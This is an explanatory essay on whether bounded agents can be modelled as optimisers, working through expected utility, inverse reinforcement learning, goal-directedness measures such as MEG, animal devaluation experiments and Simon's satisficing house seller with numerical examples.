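# Can the reasoning of finite agents be modelled as optimisation toward ends?

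## What it means to model reasoning as optimisation

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind an agent's choices. An agent is anything, usually a person, that can deliberate and act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives examples that range from choosing between the bus and a taxi to choosing to pursue a demanding political career. The standard theory treats a rational agent as an optimiser that takes whichever available action best serves its ends. An end, or goal, is an outcome or condition toward which an agent directs its choices.

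The most extreme version of this agent is the economists' "economic man". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes him as having complete information about his options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the ability to solve the often very complex problem of working out which is best. No person, animal or machine is like that. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, coined the term "bounded rationality" for the rationality of agents with limited information, time, memory and computing power. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether to model such agents as optimisers whose problem includes these limits, or to describe their reasoning in some other way. Much of this disagreement depends on what the word "optimise" commits a modeller to, which is easier to see in a small case.

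### A bus, a taxi and a train

Suppose that a traveller has to catch a train on a rainy morning and can reach the station by bus or by taxi. She has a bus pass, so the bus costs her nothing, but in the rain it arrives in time on only 70 mornings out of 100. The taxi arrives in time on 95, for a fare that she would rather keep. Her ends are to catch the train and to save money. A utility function puts numbers on the outcomes, higher for those that serve her ends better. Let catching the train count for 100, missing it for 0, and let the fare take 20 off either. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

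bus: 0.70 × 100 + 0.30 × 0 = 70

taxi: 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × (−20) = 75

The taxi scores 5 more than the bus. On dry mornings the bus is in time on 90 days out of 100, so it scores 90 to the taxi's 75. "Taxi in the rain, bus otherwise" is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation (here always 0 or 1). Icard's *Resource Rationality* (2023) calls this a "strategy", meaning only a pattern of dispositions. The traveller has a policy if there is something she would do in each kind of weather, whether or not she has ever put the rule into words.

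The sum belongs to instrumental rationality, which consists in doing what best serves one's ends, whatever they are, so it has no bearing on whether she is right to want the train. Icard builds his account on this thin notion, and its conclusions always take the form "if this is what it means for things to go well, and these are the agent's capacities, then this is the best way to proceed." The numbers need not be the agent's own. An engineer can stipulate them to define a task, a biologist can count offspring, and an economist can infer them from what a person chooses. Some philosophers have identified utility with pleasure.

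Taking the average is also the modeller's choice. A very cautious traveller might instead pick the action with the least bad worst outcome. She would then take the bus, since with the taxi she could miss the train and have to pay for the taxi as well. Icard borrows a sharper example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. A bird can lay ten eggs in one nest or five in each of two, and each nest has one chance in ten of escaping predators. Either way, one egg survives on average. But the probability that no eggs survive is 0.9 with one nest and 0.81 with two, so a line of birds that splits its eggs is more likely to last. Most of the theory uses expected utility, but that choice needs to be justified.

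### From preferences to numbers

The best-known defence also explains where numbers like 100 and 20 could come from. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to extract them from preferences. Their agent compares prospects, that is, lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The bus in the rain is one such prospect. The agent's preferences have to meet three conditions:

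- Ordering: the agent can rank any two prospects or is indifferent between them, and if P is at least as good as Q, and Q as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- Continuity: if Q lies between P and R in the ranking, some gamble that yields P with one probability and R otherwise is exactly as good as Q.
- Independence: if P is at least as good as Q, the order stays the same when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third prospect.

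For any agent who meets these conditions there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks every prospect P by the value of

V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities. The agent finds P at least as good as Q exactly when V(P) is at least as large as V(Q).

For the traveller, the best outcome is catching the train by bus, and the worst is missing it after paying for a taxi. Catching the train by taxi lies in between, so by continuity some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good. If she is indifferent when the gamble gives the best outcome with probability 5/6, then catching the train by taxi has utility 5/6, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Suppose that, by the same method, missing the train by bus has utility 1/6. By independence, we can then replace every outcome in a prospect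 with its matching gamble, which reduces the prospect to a single probability of getting the best outcome. This probability is the prospect's expected utility, about 0.79 for the taxi and 0.75 for the bus. These are the earlier figures on a new scale (add 20, then divide by 120). Multiplying all utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the ranking of actions.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument starts with preferences and derives utilities from them. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, contrasts it with the theory Daniel Bernoulli published in 1738. Read as psychology, Bernoulli's theory has the agent determine the utility of each outcome, multiply it by the outcome's probability, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent simply picks the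 prospect she most prefers, without using the utility function to decide. Their theorem therefore represents choices but doesn't specify the thinking behind them. *Decision Theory*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, likewise treats expected utility as a way to assess the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure rational agents must follow.

Each condition has its critics. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between caring for an ailing parent and joining a resistance movement. Someone in that position may neither prefer one course nor be indifferent, and then ordering fails. An agent who would not trade any amount of one good for another violates continuity. Independence is the least accurate description of how people choose. Maurice Allais in 1953 and Daniel Ellsberg in 1961 reported patterns of choice under risk and under unknown odds that led other theorists to drop it. Some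 experiments report that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality points out, many of the experiments compare a person's preferences at different times. People can change their minds between those times, and the conditions apply only to preferences held at a single moment.

### As-if models and process models

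An as-if model predicts choices by treating the agent as an optimiser, without any claim that the agent computes an optimum. A process model is also meant to describe the steps by which the agent reaches the choice. Moscati traces the as-if reading of expected utility to a 1948 paper by the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage. They wrote that individuals "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility", and thought it irrelevant whether people report such calculations or psychologists find evidence of them.

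Friedman turned this into a general doctrine in 1953. He argued that the test of a theory is how well it predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain, and that the realism of its assumptions is not a separate test. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion and could solve them at a glance. Nobody believes that he does, but the equations predict his shots because he would not be an expert if he could not somehow get the same results. Readers can easily miss Friedman's condition that a hypothesis must include a specification of where it works. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum is very nearly right for a compact ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather, so anyone who uses it has to specify which cases it covers.

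Opponents of as-if models want more than prediction. Moscati cites the behavioural economists Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein, for whom the final test of a theory is whether it identifies the actual causes of behaviour. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-if behavioral economics*, accept that aim but argue that behavioural economists fail to achieve it, because many of their "psychological" models only add parameters to fit the choices and specify no realistic mental process. Moscati argues that even the simple rules of thumb Gigerenzer favours involve steps too demanding for people to carry out, consciously or unconsciously, so they too are as-if models, which he considers legitimate. This is a judgement about what minds can do and about the present state of decision theory, and he allows that later models might not be as-if models.

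The two kinds of model need different evidence. To support an as-if model of the traveller, a researcher can vary the fare and the reliability of the bus and record which transport the traveller chooses. A process model also needs evidence about the steps in her reasoning, such as how long she hesitates, what she looks up, and in what order.

### Who does the optimising

If the agent need not compute the optimum, a good fit between model and behaviour may still need explaining, and there is more than one possible explanation. The traveller may do the sum on her doorstep. A friend may have done it once and written "taxi if it rains" on a card that the traveller obeys. Or she may have formed the habit after missing enough trains over the years. These three travellers behave alike on every ordinary morning, but they behave differently when the taxi fare doubles. The expected utility of the taxi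 falls to 55, so the traveller who calculates switches to the bus that day. The one with the card goes on taking taxis until her friend revises it, and the one with the habit changes slowly, if at all.

Every designer is in the position of the friend with the card. In one of Icard's examples, an engineer building a system of valves and pumps to manage stormwater scores how bad each outcome is and works out which settings keep the average score low. The valves then open and close without comparing outcomes.

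Learning and natural selection can produce similar results without a designer. Friedman remarked that the leaves of a tree lie as if each one sought the most sunlight, and explained that leaves grow more densely, or more of them survive, where there is more sun. He argued similarly that firms whose habits happen to bring in high returns grow, while others shrink. Learning works within one lifetime. In a simple method Icard describes, the learner keeps a running score for every action in every situation and adjusts it after each reward. Under mild conditions, if the learner tries every action often enough, the scores converge on values that show which policy is best. Like the traveller's habit, the old scores may be nearly useless when the rewards change.

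Icard argues that an optimising model of a real mind is credible only if something in the agent's evolution, development, learning or present reasoning plausibly pushed it towards the optimum. He also takes seriously the objection that, for some problems, the best policy is so hard to find that neither evolution nor the agent could be relied on to find it.

### Choosing the better option more often

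Real choices are rarely as regular as "taxi in the rain". In a classic type of experiment, people choose between two levers, one of which pays out on 70 per cent of trials and the other on the remaining 30 per cent. The best policy is to pull the better lever every time, which wins 70 per cent of trials. People often pull it only about 70 per cent of the time, which wins 58 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

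Modellers commonly describe such behaviour with the softmax rule, under which an agent chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best. The probability of action a is proportional to exp(βU(a)), where U(a) is its expected utility, exp is the exponential function and β is a number, zero or more, that sets how sharply the agent favours better actions. With two actions, the probability of the taxi is

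p(taxi) = exp(75β) / (exp(75β) + exp(70β)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5β)).

At β = 0 the traveller takes the taxi on 50 per cent of rainy mornings, at 0.1 on 62 per cent, at 0.2 on 73 per cent, and at 1 on more than 99 per cent. For a given β, these probabilities depend only on the difference of 5 between the utilities, so adding a constant to all the utilities changes nothing. Multiplying them by ten does change the probabilities, unless the modeller also divides β by ten. A value of β therefore means little without its utility scale.

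The formula does not specify the source of the randomness, and Icard sets out several readings. On one, every traveller in a crowd is a strict optimiser, but their utilities differ in ways the researcher cannot see, and β reflects the researcher's ignorance. On another, a single traveller's valuations fluctuate from day to day. Icard also derives the rule from a limit on the agent. He assumes that choosing at random takes no effort and that every departure from it takes some, which he measures with a formula from information theory. The policy that best balances expected utility against this effort is then exactly the softmax rule, so the apparent noise is part of an optimum. On this reading, a high β means that controlling one's choices takes little effort.

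### Limits, and questions for any such model

An agent's limits can show in ways other than randomness. The traveller's information is limited because she cannot know whether today's bus is late. Her time is limited because the train leaves while she deliberates, and her memory because she cannot recall every late bus of the past year. Computation is limited even for an agent who has all the facts. Simon's example was chess, where finding the best move by the exact method would require a player to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Standard decision theory leaves out the limit on computation because it assumes logical omniscience, which means that agents know every logical consequence of what they believe.

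Simon insisted that an organism's internal limits are as much a part of its problem as external conditions such as the weather. A modeller can treat such a limit as a penalty, so that each minute of thought counts against the result, or as a fixed constraint that rules some policies out. Many economists concluded that people are optimisers once the modeller has listed the constraints. Simon instead proposed that people satisfice, meaning that they search until an option meets a set standard and then take it. The economists' position is also awkward because an optimisation problem with constraints is often harder to solve than the same problem without them, so the more limits a modeller adds, the less likely it is that the agent solves the problem in its head.

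The same questions therefore arise for a mouse in a maze, a person selling a house, a computer program deciding when to stop computing, and a mathematician at work: what the end is, whether it belongs to the agent or to the observer, what is limited, who or what does the optimising, and what changes over time. The traveller's odds change with the weather, but her ends may change too. The theorem covers only preferences at a single moment, so it doesn't determine which of her successive ends should count.

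The model can be refuted only if the modeller fixes the end, the limits and β using one set of choices and then predicts another. One bus ride in the rain would not refute it, because the modeller can always add that she enjoys the bus, or was tired, or has a low β. A long run of choices is stronger evidence. If she took the bus on most rainy mornings while the odds and the fare stayed the same, no positive β could reconcile her choices with the utilities above. Icard makes the related point that a modeller who has to use one conversion rate between effort and reward for every policy has far less room to explain away whatever the agent does.

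## Whether a mouse in a maze is after the cheese

A mouse starts each run in the middle of a very short maze. An experimenter has put cheese at the left end or the right end, with equal probability, and the mouse can smell which end it is at. The mouse goes towards the cheese on 80 per cent of runs and away from it on the rest. Most observers would conclude that it is after the cheese. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use this example to ask how strongly such behaviour supports that conclusion.

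We used the model to calculate the traveller's best action from her known ends. With the mouse, we have to infer the ends from the actions, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A reward function, which assigns a number to each step, takes the place of the utility function. In the inverse problem, an observer tries to infer this reward function from the actions.

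### Every behaviour maximises something

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, this set always includes a reward of zero everywhere. If nothing the mouse does affects its reward, running to the cheese and sitting still are both optimal. The same is true for any other constant reward.

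Functions that look less trivial can also fit anything. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) considers a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. One can describe the thermostat as having that goal, and a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill, or even of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

The claim that the mouse maximises some utility function is therefore trivial, since no behaviour could refute it. To say something informative, the observer has to name a function, or at least restrict which functions are allowed. Ng and Russell looked for the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out constant rewards, under which no policy outperforms any other. But their method assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal, and a mouse that goes the wrong way on one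 run in five does not behave optimally for getting cheese.

### Planners and rewards

To explain imperfect behaviour, an observer has to account for the agent's biases and mistakes as well as its end. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) include those biases and mistakes in a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function together explain a policy if the planner, applied to that reward function, produces exactly that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann wanted to know whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any agent.

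A second mouse always goes to the cheese unless a lamp is shining on it, in which case it always goes to the other end. A natural explanation is that it wants cheese and the lamp makes it panic. The table lists this pair and four others that predict exactly the same behaviour.

| Planner | What brings reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the best action, but the worst one when the lamp shines on the cheese | Getting cheese |
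| Always picks the action with the highest immediate reward | Doing exactly what this mouse does |
| Produces this behaviour whatever the reward | Nothing |
| Always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Doing anything except what this mouse does |
| Picks the worst action, but the best one when the lamp shines on the cheese | Avoiding cheese |

The third planner ignores reward, so it would fit the behaviour equally well if paired with any other reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

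Some ambiguities in this field are harmless, such as the free choice of a utility scale. Others can be reduced, as when an observer narrows down an optimal agent's rewards by watching it in many different environments. More watching does not resolve the ambiguity in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and all five explanations still fit. This matters in practice because someone who wanted to help the mouse would bring it cheese under the first explanation and take the cheese away under the last.

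### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument against relying on the rule has four steps.

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can recover the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra instruction. So no pair that explains the policy can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
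2. Starting from the policy, a few lines of code are enough to build each of the three middle pairs in the table. Those pairs are therefore close to the minimum length.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes two minus signs. The first and last pairs in the table therefore have nearly the same length, and simplicity cannot decide between a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants to avoid it.
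4. The natural explanation contains information that the policy lacks, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. It is therefore likely to be longer than the three middle pairs.

The first three steps are close to proofs, but they require a programming language that keeps the conversions short, as ordinary languages do. Program length depends on the language, and someone could design one in which the natural explanation has the shortest program.

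The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with cases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number (the last digits of a person's social security number) changes how much that person will pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what people really want would have to specify the size of the effect for each product and person. The extra length may be slight for a mouse with a single flaw, so this step is much more convincing for people than for mice. But the first three steps already leave the observer of the mouse with a near tie. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not break the tie.

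Further assumptions about the planner or the reward function do break the tie between the pairs that fit the mouse's behaviour equally well. If we assume that the mouse takes better actions more often than worse ones, as under the softmax rule with a positive β, we eliminate the planners that ignore reward or seek the lowest. If we also assume that reward depends on where the cheese ends up and not on the mouse's movements as such, we eliminate the reward for "doing exactly what this mouse does". Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and no observation of the agent can supply them. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

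An observer who assumes that mice make only random mistakes will see the second mouse avoid lit cheese every time and conclude that it dislikes lit cheese. If the lamp makes the mouse panic, that conclusion is false.

Looking inside an agent may help identify its ends when its behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want the money and reckon from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confident play that he holds the two cards. She takes the same action in both cases, although the two ends are exact opposites in this hand. But a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half is different from one that estimates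 it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. An observer who wanted to use this kind of evidence with a brain would first have to work out which parts of the brain represent the cards, Bob and winning.

### Rats that no longer want the food

Psychologists also approach the problem with a behavioural test that changes how much an outcome is worth to the animal. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported experiments in which hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet, while another kind arrived whether they pressed or not. In a separate phase, without the lever, the experimenters let the rats eat one of the two foods and then injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Some rats so acquired an aversion to the food they had earned, and others to the free food. The rats could then press the lever again, but neither food was delivered.

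Withholding the food is essential because, if each press had still produced a pellet that the rat now found disgusting, the rat could have learned from the pellets to stop pressing. Without pellets, a rat has a reason to press less only if it connects pressing with that particular food and the food with its new, lower value. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness itself does not explain the difference.

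In 1982 Adams had some rats make 100 rewarded presses before the devaluation and others make 500. After 100 presses, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed less than rats without one. After 500, the aversion made no clear difference, and the rats kept pressing even though they would no longer eat the pellets. Psychologists call the first kind of pressing goal-directed and the second a habit. The overtrained rats resemble the traveller who keeps taking taxis out of habit after the fare has doubled.

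The test does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer already knows what the rat would do after an injection. A planner that ignores reward could also produce "press before the injection, stop after it". Adams and Dickinson's interpretation depends on the further assumption that the injection changes the value of the food but not how the rat chooses. This assumption is modest, and the comparison between the two foods supports it. The test is also stricter than everyday judgement. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, cite a later argument by Dickinson and Cecilia Heyes that only strict laboratory tests can establish intentions in animals, so a mouse's approach to food is not enough.

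### Scoring the mouse in bits

A devaluation test sorts behaviour into two kinds, but MacDermott and colleagues wanted to measure how goal-directed a system is. They started from the work of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. From the intentional stance, we predict its behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires (Dennett, quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, *Agents and Devices*, 2018). MacDermott and colleagues take from Dennett the idea that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

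1. Choose the decision to explain and a candidate utility function. Here the decision is which way the mouse goes, and the utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not.
2. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. "Most random" means having the highest entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. This choice avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. In a single choice like this one, the resulting policies follow the softmax rule, with β running through all values, including negative ones.
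3. For each of these policies, take the logarithm of the probability it gives to whatever the mouse does, and average over the mouse's actual behaviour. Subtract the same average for a policy that picks every action with equal probability.
4. The largest result is the mouse's MEG for that utility function.

For a single decision among n actions, this comes to

MEG = max over β of E[log p(a) − log(1/n)],

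where a is the action taken, p(a) is the probability that the softmax policy gives it in that situation, and E is the average over what the agent actually does. When there are several decisions, the terms for each are added inside the average.

The first mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. With utilities of 1 and 0, the softmax policy does so with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β)). The table gives results for four values of β in bits, using base-2 logarithms.

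| β | Predicted probability of going to the cheese | Gain over random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.15 bits |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.28 bits |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.08 bits |

The best prediction has the mouse's own success rate, and its gain is

0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 1 = 0.28 bits.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that chose at random would score 0. A mouse that goes to the cheese on eight runs out of ten scores 0.28 bits per run. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make this 0.19 out of a maximum of 0.69.) The score measures the evidence for the best-fitting policy over random choice. Ten runs give 2.8 bits, so the mouse's record is about seven times (2 to the power 2.8) as probable under that policy as under random choice.

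A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.28, with β at −1.39. MacDermott and colleagues note that, under their definition, the worst possible policy is as goal-directed as the best. They defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely it is that the agent's performance is an accident. They also offer a signed version of the score, which is negative whenever the agent does worse than random choice. The signed version is better suited to asking whether the mouse is after the cheese, because it distinguishes seeking the cheese from avoiding it.

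The measure deals with the triviality problem in two ways. An agent scores zero for anything it cannot influence, and it scores zero on a constant utility function because every policy does equally well. The function that rewards the mouse for its own movements is harder to exclude. If the candidate utilities can depend directly on the mouse's actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, so the observer has to choose target variables that leave the actions out, such as whether the mouse ends up with cheese.

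MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on simulated agents in a grid with a cliff along the top edge. When the goal was a single square, the optimal policy scored 37.8 for the reward it was built to maximise. When they widened the goal to three squares, the score fell to 16.8, because more policies do well at an easier task, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When they searched instead for the utility function that best predicted each policy, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the agents kept heading for the nearest squares and so looked strongly directed at those.

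MEG also has trouble separating ends from means. Suppose the mouse's movements affect the cheese only by affecting whether it gets past a certain door. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse then scores at least as high for the door as for the cheese, under the best-fitting utility function. A devaluation test could separate the two, because a mouse that wanted only the cheese would lose interest in the door once the cheese made it ill. The score also depends on the circumstances in which the agent is observed, so a habitual rat and a goal-directed one that press equally often during training get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the agent's circumstances, as the devaluation experiments do, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

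### Agents and devices

MEG compares a mouse that pursues cheese with a mouse that moves at random. But plenty of behaviour is neither purposeful nor random, and Orseau and colleagues compare purpose with simple reaction. They describe a system both as an agent, deriving its behaviour from a goal, and as a device, specifying its response to each input directly. They first give the two descriptions equal probability, then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, to see which predicts the behaviour better.

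Their test case is a triangle that moves about a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent description, the triangle wants one of the balloons and takes a best step towards it, apart from some proportion of errors. Under the device description, each move depends only on what is in front of the triangle and on its previous move, which gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible rules without randomness. The table shows the misfit of each description, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed moves. Lower is better, and each point of difference changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

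| Behaviour of the triangle | Misfit as device | Misfit as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route favours the agent description by about 940 to 1. The clumsy route to the blue balloon favours it even more, because that balloon is hard to reach and no simple set of reactions would lead there. A short rule about turning explains the wall-following triangle better than the goal of avoiding walls that an onlooker might attribute to it. The random triangle is probably a device (92 per cent), although neither description predicts it well. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course for another. With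 a single fixed goal, the agent description had a misfit of 92.1, worse than the device description's 64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for an occasional change of goal, the agent description's misfit fell to 30.3. Changing goals is therefore compatible with agency if it is rare.

This comparison gives less support than MEG does to the view that the mouse is after the cheese. In a maze with one choice, "go towards the smell" is a complete reactive rule and about as short as "it wants the cheese". Dennett placed the thermostat on the same borderline, since it can be described equally briefly as following a rule or as keeping the room near a set temperature. In a large maze where the mouse found short routes from many starting points, the list of reactions would grow while the description of the goal stayed the same. Similarly, the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without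 searching ahead only reacts to the board, but describing its reactions would take a huge list of numbers, so it is natural to treat it as trying to win.

### Missing cheese and other cheeses

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such procedure can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, the maze contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good for obtaining cheese, so a mouse that is searching for it is indistinguishable from one that is wandering about. They conclude that MEG counts any agent as goal-directed towards everything it cannot influence. This objection to the definition fails because the score in such a maze is zero. They acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that all behaviours are then equally goal-directed. The example does show a real limit of the measure, since a mouse that longs for cheese in an empty maze gets the same zero as a mouse that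 has no interest in cheese. MacDermott and colleagues accept the general point, warning that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness is not evidence of its absence.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. An observer can always write a more detailed description of the goal that fits the same runs. The mouse also may not represent the goal as the observer describes it, since it may have learned only to look for something yellow.

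Examining a mouse's brain may not show whether the mouse is after the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that mice encode how far they have progressed through a task, which need not involve an explicit representation of the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from the networks' internal numbers which task each had learned. The program did no better than chance. This suggests that one goal can correspond to many different internal arrangements, but it is weak evidence about brains because the tasks were artificial and the program saw only raw numbers.

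### Scores that depend on a frame

Abel and colleagues argue more generally that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, a set of prior choices about what to count. They argue that each of four conditions for agency requires such a choice: a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. When a person uses a stick to feel the way, an observer can count the stick as part of the person or of the surroundings. Whether an action starts inside the system depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. Because of the triviality problem, a further principle is needed to separate meaningful goals from empty ones. A rule that always gives the same response to the same input counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if adapting means changing the rule. They offer this as a philosophical argument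 and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work.

Most of this is correct, but it matters little for the mouse. MEG requires an observer to choose a decision, a target and a set of possible utility functions, and Orseau and colleagues call their own definition of agency relative. But once the observer has made these choices, the behaviour determines the score. The mouse that goes to the cheese on 80 per cent of runs scores 0.28 bits for the goal of reaching the cheese. The cheese is on the left half of the time, so the mouse goes left on half of its runs and scores zero for the goal of reaching the left end of the maze. Both scores are relative to a candidate goal, but the difference between them is still a fact about the mouse. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, and two observers who agree on the frame can still find out which of two trains is faster.

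Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as tools if their users state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They object to treating a score as the discovery of a property that the system has on its own. We can therefore still ask whether the mouse is after the cheese, if we specify what "after the cheese" excludes. If it excludes being after just any food, the experimenter can put bread at the other end. If it excludes wandering about, repeated ordinary trials are enough. If it excludes habit, the experimenter has to make the cheese unattractive and watch where the mouse goes next.

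## How a house seller settles for a good enough offer

Observers had to guess at the mouse's end, but a person selling a house has an obvious one, which is to get a good price. The hard part is getting it. Buyers turn up one at a time over weeks or months, and the seller has to accept or refuse each offer without knowing what the next buyer would pay. A buyer she refuses usually goes elsewhere.

### Simon's seller

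Herbert Simon used the example of a house seller in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) to show how someone can choose sensibly without the knowledge that economic theory assumes. The seller regards $15,000 as acceptable. She rates every price as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the boundary between the two is her aspiration level. She satisfices by taking the first offer that reaches that level.

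Simon's seller counts both $16,000 and $25,000 as satisfactory, which invites the objection that any sensible seller would rather have $25,000. Simon replied that she may never face both offers at once. When she has an offer of $16,000, $25,000 is only a possibility, and she just has to judge whether the offer she has is enough. If several satisfactory offers arrive on the same day, she takes the highest.

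A satisficing seller needs only one number, whereas a seller who maximised expected utility would need a value and a probability for every outcome. Simon tried a similar simplification on two chess positions. Sixteen moves from such a position allow about 10²⁴ legal lines of play, but a player looking only for a clearly winning line had to examine fewer than 100.

Satisficing also works for a seller with several ends. She may care about the price, the moving date and whether the buyer will look after the garden, without knowing how many dollars a month's delay is worth. She can set an acceptable level for each and take the first offer that meets them all. She can do this even if her preferences violate the ordering condition, in which case von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would give her no utility function.

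A seller's aspiration level rises when she finds satisfactory offers easily and falls when she doesn't, so if she starts too high, it eventually falls to a price some buyer will pay. Simon called this a "vague principle" and gave no formula for it. A more persistent seller might keep her level and widen the search instead, for example by advertising in another town.

In a 1956 companion paper, Simon asked how well an organism with very limited foresight could do. His imaginary organism needs only food and wanders over a surface of branching paths until it sees some. Suppose one branching point in 10,000 holds food, ten paths lead on from each point, and the organism sees three moves ahead and can last 100 moves without eating. Each move brings 1,000 new points into view, which gives it about a 10 per cent chance of seeing food. It has 97 moves to spot food in time to reach it, and its chance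 of failing is below one in 10,000. If it saw only one move ahead, it would fail about 90 per cent of the time. Whether a simple rule is good enough therefore depends on the environment as well as on the organism.

### Calculating the best price to hold out for

Economists have a rival account, in which the level at which the seller accepts an offer is the solution to an optimisation problem. This account grew out of a 1961 paper by George Stigler. *Search* (McMillan and Rothschild 1994) sets out the standard version, in which a searcher pays a fixed cost for each opportunity and then either keeps it or pays for another.

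Suppose each offer for the house, including the first, costs the seller 2,000 dollars in advertising and upkeep. Offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 200,000 and 300,000 dollars, whatever the earlier ones were. She knows all this and has no deadline. Her prospects are the same after every refusal, so the lowest price she should accept is always the same. Economists call it the reservation price, r.

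At the best r, she is indifferent between accepting an offer of exactly r and paying for one more. The next offer beats r with probability (300,000 − r)/100,000, and when it does, it beats it by (300,000 − r)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain from one more offer, which has to equal its cost:

(300,000 − r)²/200,000 = 2,000

300,000 − r = 20,000

r = 280,000.

To see what any other level would bring, take the average price of the offers she would accept and subtract the cost of finding one. If an offer has one chance in five of being high enough, she needs five offers on average. In general,

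net proceeds = (r + 300,000)/2 − 2,000 × 100,000/(300,000 − r).

| Lowest price she accepts | Chance that an offer is high enough | Offers expected | Average sale price | Net proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (any offer) | 100% | 1 | 250,000 | 248,000 |
| 260,000 | 40% | 2.5 | 280,000 | 275,000 |
| 280,000 | 20% | 5 | 290,000 | 280,000 |
| 290,000 | 10% | 10 | 295,000 | 275,000 |
| 298,000 | 2% | 50 | 299,000 | 199,000 |

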